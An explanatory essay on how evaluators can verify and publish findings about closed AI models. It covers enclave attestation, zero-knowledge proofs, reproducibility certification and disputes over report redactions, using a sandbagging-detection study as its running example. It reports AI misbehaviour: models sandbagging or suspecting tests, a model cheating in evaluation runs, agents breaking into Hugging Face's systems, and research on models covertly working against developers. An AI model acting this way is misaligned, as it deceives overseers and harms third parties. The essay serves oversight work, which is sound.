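| The chip's attestation report | The same | The signature came from a genuine enclave |

A key created inside the enclave for that one session signs the whole record. The agency publishes the approved hashes in advance, in a log that nobody can change unnoticed, so anyone can check the record against those hashes without seeing the model.

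A hash of the weights reveals nothing about them, because nobody can guess a terabyte of numbers, but a hash of a small settings file is less safe. If the number of layers is the only unknown, a reader can hash the file with one layer, then two, and so on until the result matches. The enclave should therefore add a long, secret random number to every small file before hashing it.

Hashes can also be used to verify evidence that stays inside the enclave. The enclave can hash each of the 200 transcripts, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one 32-byte hash remains, which the team can publish. If a regulator later reads one of the 12 withheld transcripts in the enclave, they need only eight more hashes to confirm that it belongs to the original set.

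### What a signature can't show

Bicakci claims little for the signature, since the enclave will still sign a bad result if the model is biased or the scoring rules are bad. If the sandbagging team mislabelled its test questions, the signature on its 91.2% figure would still be valid. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

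In an AI enclave, the developer supplies both the model and its hash. The signature shows that the team tested that file, but the developer's customers might be using another one. *Attestable Audits* therefore adds a step in which the enclave that serves customers looks up the audit in a public log, compares the audited hash with that of the model it has loaded, and stops if they differ. The enclave then signs each answer together with the audit result. The developer would have to serve every customer from an enclave, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the prototype, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of that difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor. According to the paper, the overhead could be as small as fivefold with suitable graphics chips.

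Signatures don't prevent selective reporting either. If a team tries 20 worthless probes and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the enclave will sign that result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that did the same with models, testing 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then publishing the top scorer. The enclave should number every run in its log, including failed ones, so that readers can see how many attempts came before the published result.

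### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

Anyone who relies on a signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and later produces a file that lets anyone verify that those weights generated a particular text but reveals nothing else about the weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would "sign" outputs in this way, and it has since released a system called FlashProve.

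Proofs take much less compute than they used to, but still far more than running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competitor to FlashProve and compares the two. The other figures in the table come from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model tested | Time, compared with a normal run | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
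|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 249 to 341 times | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 50 times | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 71 to 93 times the time to process the prompt | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the tests used different hardware and FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text.

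Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and costs 6.4 cents. Proving 10,000 such answers would take the chip about 11 days and cost $640, which would be acceptable for an important audit. But a single proof is more than five times as large as the strict project budget of 25 MB, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends the current version only for open models. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes milliseconds because it reveals only a sample of the computation, but this reveals some of the weights.

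The proof may also be about a slightly different model, because Sable and FlashProve replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that every step has one exact answer. In Solberg's test, the converted model's preferred next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. That may be close enough for a general knowledge test, but a finding about subtle changes in behaviour might not hold for the converted model. Song avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the real computation, though with the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation for an answer and still pass. All these systems are built to prove which text a model produced, so the sandbagging team would need an extended version that covers its probe.

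A trusted person inside the enclave can run the program again, using about as much compute as the original run. Song notes that reruns work well when the checker has the weights, the full text and the random seed, a combination that customers of a closed model never have. A certifier working in the enclave could have all three.

### Reruns by an accredited outsider

Economists have had the same problem with tax and health records, which their readers aren't allowed to see. Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019), in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, proposed in the journal *Science* that a trusted third party should check whether such results reproduce. A French non-profit agency called cascad now does this with CASD, the secure centre through which researchers use confidential French data. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the procedure:

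1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, commented code and a file naming the datasets, the software and the version of every library.
2. CASD sets up a temporary virtual machine containing the code and the confidential data. It is separate from the one the researcher used.
3. A cascad employee, accredited by France's committee on statistical confidentiality, runs the code and compares the results with the tables and figures in the paper.
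4. cascad sends the author a certificate, and the code and paper go into a public archive unless the author objects.

The reviewer highlights every discrepancy in orange, and the certifiers then seal and archive the environment with its data and code, according to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*. The whole process takes 15 to 30 days. cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the first virtual machine on a project and charges €2,000 for each later one.

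Failed reruns are common. *The role of third-party verification in research reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2023), written by cascad's co-founder, describes a project in which 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad reran their code, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Earlier studies in economics and finance had success rates as low as 14%, mainly because of bugs and missing files. A developer should therefore not treat a failed rerun as a sign of misconduct, and a research team should request certification while it still has access and can fix its code.

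A rerun can succeed even when the paper's conclusion is wrong. Pérignon notes that certifiers don't check whether the code does what the paper claims, or whether the authors made up their data. In the sandbagging study, a certifier who reran the code on the same mislabelled questions would get 91.2% again.

Few researchers seem to ask for certification when it is voluntary. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, while Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles based on CASD data. One certifier can also serve many journals. The 134 articles appeared in 91 journals, each of which would otherwise have needed its own accreditation to see the data. A developer would probably find it easier to admit one certifier than 91 sets of reviewers.

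Before the research starts, the access agreement should name someone to certify the findings inside the enclave, so the developer can't refuse the certifier entry after an unwelcome result. In 2020, *The Lancet* retracted a study of chloroquine and COVID-19 two weeks after publishing it, because the company holding the data wouldn't give it to independent reviewers.

### What can prevent a rerun

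Even with a fixed random seed, rounding differences can change a model's answer. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Solberg explains that the order can change with the software and with how many requests the machine handles at once. If the difference changes a single token, all the later ones can change too.

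Results vary more if the team samples tokens at random without fixing the seed. *Attestable Audits* tested the same compressed model on 500 multiple-choice questions in three machine configurations, and the model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. The paper attributes these differences to random sampling, but a certifier who expected identical scores would have rejected all three.

The team should therefore agree on a tolerance with the certifier before the rerun. It can be very narrow if the certifier applies the saved probe to the saved transcripts, because only rounding errors remain. Generating new transcripts is a tougher test that needs a wider tolerance. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, chance alone could easily move the score by 3 percentage points between runs.

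Other obstacles are administrative. The developer may have retired the version of the model that the team's probe or adapter was made for. Charnock and colleagues propose a minimum access period of 20 business days, which is about as long as a French certification takes, so a team that applies on its last day of access couldn't correct anything. Security rules could also require a team to destroy evidence. The controls RUSI recommends include destruction of data, which, read literally, would cover the adapters and transcripts that a certifier needs.

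### What the enclave should keep

Rebuilding the original computing environment is the hardest and slowest part of cascad's work, apart from getting access to restricted data. An enclave can avoid this step by saving the environment when the team finishes. The periods in the table are suggestions, since no established standard covers closed AI models.

| What to keep | Typical size | For how long |
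|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 1 TB for a trillion weights at 8 bits | While anyone relies on the finding, and at least five years |
| Probes and adapters | 16 kB to 200 MB each | As long as the model |
| Software, settings and a note of the chips used | Several gigabytes | As long as the model |
| Test questions, labels, seeds and full transcripts | Up to a few hundred megabytes | As long as the model |
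| Activations | Hundreds of gigabytes | Until certification ends |
| Signed records and the log of runs | Kilobytes | Permanently |

The enclave can delete the activations because it can recompute them from the model and the transcripts. Deleting them also protects evaluators' private test questions, which the developer could otherwise reconstruct. For the same reason, evaluators should encrypt the archived questions with a key they keep themselves.

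The main expense of archiving a model is guarding it, since a terabyte of disk storage is cheap. An old model can still be valuable to a thief, so every archived version needs about the same protection as the current one. The developer could store archived versions encrypted and offline, and load one only when a certifier asks for a rerun. If the developer won't keep a version for five years, it should tell the team at the start, so that certification can happen before the version is deleted.

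### Trying the finding on other models

Readers without access to the enclave can still test the method on a model they can download, if they have code they can run. Portugal's central bank, the Banco de Portugal, has a good way of producing such code. Guimarães explains in *Reproducibility with confidential data* that outside researchers at the bank's data laboratory write their code using a version of the records with added noise. Staff then run the finished code on the same noisy records and check that the output is exactly the same. They switch to the real records only after this check, and by the end everything except the data is ready to publish.

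In an enclave, an open model and made-up test questions could replace the noisy records. The sandbagging team would publish its program, the questions and the scores it got on the open model. Readers could run the program to check the scores, and read it to check whether it does what the paper says, which the certifier doesn't check. If the confidential settings are in a separate file, the team can publish the main program unchanged, so its hash will match the one in the signed record.

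A result on an open model can't replace one on the closed model, because findings don't always transfer between models. For example, the text-only lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested worked much better on one open model than on another. If the sandbagging team's method also works on three open models, readers have good reason to think it is sound. If it fails on them, the original finding could still be right, because the closed model may differ from the open ones.

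Two versions of the same model can perform differently. *Attestable Audits* ran a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B in its enclave, where it scored 51.4% on a knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. Some of that gap came from answers the software couldn't read, and without them the compressed copy scored 57.4%. On a test of toxic replies, the two versions failed at almost the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of about one reply in 500. That finding seems to have transferred, but a test with 500 prompts could have missed a moderate change in safety. A developer that puts only a compressed model in the enclave should have someone repeat the main tests on the version it sells.

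### What reports should disclose

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what outside evaluators should report, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The table compares this list with what an enclave could reasonably allow researchers to export.

| What OpenAI asks for | Possible objection to export | What the team can report instead |
|---|---|---|
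| The claim under test | None | |
| The tasks | Dangerous content, or private questions that would lose their value | The skills tested and a few harmless examples |
| The model, its settings, tools and safeguards | Internal names and unreleased safeguards | The model's hash and a general description |
| The budget in tokens, attempts, time and money | Speed and cost may hint at the model's size | Tokens and attempts |
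| How evaluators drew out the behaviour | The method may work as a jailbreak | The type of method and its success rate |
| Checks for cheating, refusals and sandbagging | The evidence is in transcripts and hidden reasoning | The number of affected cases and a random sample |

Most of this is a few pages of prose, so it uses little of the information budget. The token limit for each test matters a lot to readers. OpenAI cites a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. A score from that test would be almost meaningless without its token limit, which takes only a few bytes to report.

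The checks behind a finding are the hardest part to verify from outside the enclave. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some runs, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the test samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. In both cases, someone who saw only the scores would have reached a different conclusion from someone who read the runs or the reasoning.

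OpenAI usefully asks evaluators to say how confirmed cases of this kind affected the score, but it doesn't ask them to publish the transcripts. Its confidentiality exception has no limits, and OpenAI is writing about tests of its own products. A better rule would require evaluators to name every item they leave out of the report and say whether a certifier has seen it. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, so it only partly covers a study of sandbagging.

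### A minimum evidence package

For the probing study, the team could support its claim with the following exports. The sizes are estimates for a test with 10,000 questions.

| Export | Size | What it lets readers do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record, including one hash for all the transcripts | 10 kB | Confirm which program ran on which model |
| Accuracy at 21 relative depths, with error margins | 2 kB | See the finding |
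| The probe's rounded score for each question | 20 kB | Recalculate the main accuracy or try another threshold |
| 200 transcripts that the enclave picked at random, minus dangerous ones | 1.6 MB | Judge whether the labels make sense |
| The program, with made-up questions and scores from an open model | 100 kB | Find mistakes and try the method elsewhere |
| Report with OpenAI's items, the number of runs and a list of what is missing | 20 kB | Judge how far the finding reaches |
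| The certifier's report, with all discrepancies | 10 kB | Learn whether the rerun succeeded |
| Identifiers of the archived model, probe and software | 1 kB | Request another rerun |

Together these files total less than 2 MB, about 7% of the strict project budget. None of them needs to contain weights, activations or the model's dimensions, and 200 ordinary answers are of little use for distillation. If the transcripts come from an unreleased model without safety training, the developer may reasonably want to keep them inside. The remaining files would total about 160 kB, but readers would then rely on the certifier to judge whether the answers labelled as sandbagging look like sandbagging, so the certifier should also read a random sample of the transcripts.

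## Who decides what may be published

A finding can satisfy every limit on data and still go unpublished. Suppose the sandbagging team discovers that the model began to hide its cyber skills after a particular training stage. The sentence reporting this contains no weights and would be useless for distillation, but the developer may consider the order of its training stages a trade secret and ask the team to delete it. Readers would then know that the model hides skills, but they couldn't judge whether the next model, trained in the same way, is likely to do so too.

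This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith, because its own staff decide what counts as a secret, some of them may dislike the finding, and outsiders can't check a decision about a passage they haven't seen.

### Secrets that are also evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps compute and training information private for commercial reasons, but evaluators often need this information. For example, one of Anthropic's earlier safety arguments depended partly on a new model being similar to its predecessors. METR could assess the argument because Anthropic told it how much effective compute had grown from one model to the next, but the public had no way to check.

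A single number can cause the same trouble. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but they leave different impressions, and only someone who had seen the private version could object to the choice.

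Deciding what to publish about causes is harder still. If AI is speeding up the development of AI, the public needs to know whether something will slow it down again, such as a shortage of data or chips. METR analyzed these bottlenecks for its November report on Anthropic, but according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis. Competitors would want the same information, because it would show which obstacles Anthropic had overcome and perhaps how.

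### The dispute over publication rights

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. He wrote that these "embedded" evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't specify how evaluators should carry it out.

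The promises then had to be written into contracts. On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the companies already use with firms that evaluate their models. Such contracts can forbid a firm from publishing confidential information in its report without the developer's consent.

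Reuters notes that the clause is ordinary in the technology business, and the people who described the talks spoke anonymously. Anthropic said the account was inaccurate as a description of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

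These replies narrow the disagreement but don't resolve it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control". OpenAI answered a question about whole reports, but a few well-chosen redactions can achieve most of what withholding the report would. Amodei's promise covered only "key findings", so a company could keep it and still remove the evidence behind those findings.

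METR set out its own terms on October 14. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A day later Anthropic announced three tiers of evaluator, which Reuters describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
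| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the agreement fixes in advance, and METR can say publicly that it finds the redactions excessive, as long as it doesn't disclose what they cover.

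SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights afterwards. Checking text on this subject before publication makes sense, because a careless paragraph could help someone make a weapon. But a right to approve the whole text also covers criticism of Anthropic, and a narrower rule would keep out dangerous instructions just as well.

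### OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report

The most detailed public account of a developer's influence on a report concerns an incident in July. Autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

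OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood said they also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. According to Reuters, they also admitted that their drafting, editing and redactions were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

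Feedback from the people under review isn't wrong in itself, and it can catch real mistakes. But the edits to emphasis and tone mattered, because these largely determine how serious an incident seems to readers who won't study the details. Readers know about the edits only because METR and Redwood chose to disclose them.

The same worry had shaped an earlier METR pilot covering several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. According to a footnote highlighted in a reader's response to METR, companies could leave the pilot silently at any time. METR also set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The statement about redactions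 could be accurate without revealing any of this, because claims that an evaluator never writes down don't need redacting.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

Anthropic has let METR publish unwelcome conclusions even where it had a right to redact evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and the published review has a section on what the public version of the report leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that another Anthropic risk report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

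In November, Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers had seen internal measurements, forecasts and benchmark scores of unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. This right was much broader than the one it has since agreed to for embedded evaluators, which covers only a closed list of categories. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

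METR published its overall conclusions freely. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but the table is limited because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

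Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful. Most competent readers would have reached METR's conclusion if the evidence had been clear, but another team might have settled on a different number from ambiguous evidence, and now no other team can try. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal (translated into German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

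Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

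The risk of speeding up the AI race is a better reason to withhold research than commercial secrecy alone, because the public also has an interest in not speeding it up. But nearly any convincing evidence of why AI development is speeding up would also help someone speed it up, so the argument applies most strongly to the most informative evidence. The company making the argument also profits from its lead, so a reviewer with no stake in that lead could apply the same test to each passage more credibly.

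### OpenAI's terms, and what evaluators may look at

The agreements OpenAI signed on November 16 show how much control over publication depends on the specific terms. OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice, and will publish two reports. The terms thezvi quotes allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

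Information from conversations with employees falls under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from a junior employee's misunderstanding. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a skipped safety test that no document mentions, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

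The other agreements limit publication earlier, by restricting which subjects evaluators can cover. Transluce, a nonprofit that will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, can't share results about internal-only models with the public. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey. Thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If evaluators aren't allowed to investigate something, there is no finding to redact, so a list of redactions wouldn't show the gap. Evaluators should publish what they asked to examine as well as what they examined. Apollo's reports will at least include the questions it couldn't assess.

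### What the parties fear

Developers' main fear is that secrets will reach rivals through people who work with several companies. This is why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The fear is reasonable because few organisations can do these evaluations, so the same evaluators work with several developers. CNBC notes that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

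Evaluators can address part of this themselves by limiting which staff have confidential information. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The team embedded at Anthropic is also closed off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions make it less likely that someone reveals a secret in conversation, but they don't help when readers need confidential information to understand the report.

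Evaluators in turn fear losing their access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. In a public letter in September, evaluators demanded, as minimum conditions, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

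The letter also says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, Faculty, doesn't meet that condition. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also paying for the work, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Independent funding is necessary, but it doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators. METR has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments over six months, and took no payment from OpenAI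 for the Hugging Face investigation, but it still tempered its report out of concern for future access.

A developer can also retaliate against its own staff. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute alone could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, and a publication clause doesn't help an evaluator publish information it never received.

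### Six rules compared

An access agreement can combine the following rules. The entries are judgements about how each would work if the agreement contained no other protection.

| Rule | What could leak | What the developer could suppress | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves the full text | Very little | Any finding, or the entire report | The evaluator, who may have to keep quiet |
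| Developer redacts from a closed list | Secrets that nobody thought to list | Evidence in the listed categories | The evaluator |
| Developer comments before a deadline | Anything the evaluator refuses to remove | Nothing for good, though it can cause delay | The evaluator |
| Evaluator discloses redactions | The subject of a secret, sometimes | As much as the redaction rule allows | Every reader |
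| Outside arbiter settles disputes | What the arbiter releases, by mistake or on purpose | Only what the arbiter accepts as secret | The arbiter |
| Regulator gets a confidential full version | Everything, if someone breaches the regulator's files | Nothing from the regulator, a lot from the public | The regulator |

Full approval by the developer does the most damage because it distorts the whole published record. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 30 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. Readers see 85 reviews, of which 15 (18%) are unfavourable, and have no reason to suspect that the true share is 30%. If evaluators could announce that a developer had blocked a review, readers would know that 15 were missing and could guess that they were unfavourable.

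A closed list is much better, provided that it is specific. A list limited to "the number of layers, the sources of training data and the names of unreleased products" would affect few findings, but an entry as broad as "training information" would let the developer delete the sandbagging team's sentence about when the model began to hide its skills. The agreement can also require the mildest change that protects the secret. The team could then write that the behaviour appeared "after a late stage of training" without naming the stage, so readers would still learn that training probably caused it.

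Lists go out of date during a long project, and a developer may find a secret in the draft that nobody foresaw. A comment period deals with this by giving the developer time, which might be ten business days, to point out errors and request further deletions before the evaluator decides and publishes. The deadline matters most when the developer is about to release the model, since a report that arrives two months later can't affect the decision to release it. But this rule leaves the final decision to the evaluator, who may not recognise what a rival could do with an innocent-looking number, and a developer that doubts the evaluator's judgement will share less.

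An arbiter could rule on the few passages where neither side gives way. The arbiter needs enough technical knowledge to see why a passage is sensitive and why a reader needs it, and mustn't depend on the developer for future work. The certifier who reruns a team's program inside the enclave would be a natural choice, because they have already seen the confidential material and wouldn't add a new risk of a leak. The arbiter could also decide whether a redaction affects the conclusions, so the public wouldn't have to take the evaluator's word for it.

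Sending the full version to a regulator preserves evidence that can't safely appear in public. METR has proposed a similar system of tiered disclosure, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur, in which companies would share some information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also acknowledged that requiring developers to disclose the risks they find gives them a reason not to look. Outside evaluation partly solves this because the developer doesn't control the search. The public still has to trust that the regulator will read the report and act on it.

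A sensible agreement for the sandbagging team would combine a short closed list, a deadline for comments, and an unrestricted right to say what is missing. The arbiter would handle disputes, and a regulator would receive the passages that stay secret. Full approval could still apply to a separate annex of working attack instructions, which few readers need.

### What the law settles

No law yet takes these decisions away from the companies. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closest. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code also says that this should leave evaluators in control of publishing their findings. These two conditions can conflict, because a contract that gives the developer approval rights may itself be a confidentiality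 obligation. The Code requires only summaries for the public, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, has a more useful rule on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets from the safety documents that the act requires it to publish, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't cover a report that an evaluator writes itself. The evaluator has only its contract to rely on, though the same wording would work well in that contract.

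Newer proposals focus on who may evaluate. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, one that sets up a framework for such organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills.

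Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. It would bring in similar organisations nationally, a provision OpenAI supports. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he intends to let the companies continue policing themselves.

Licensing would help make evaluators more independent, because a developer could no longer hire whichever firm it found most agreeable. But licensing alone doesn't give anyone the right to publish. A licensed evaluator that has signed a contract with an approval clause is still bound by that clause, unless the licensing law also voids such clauses.
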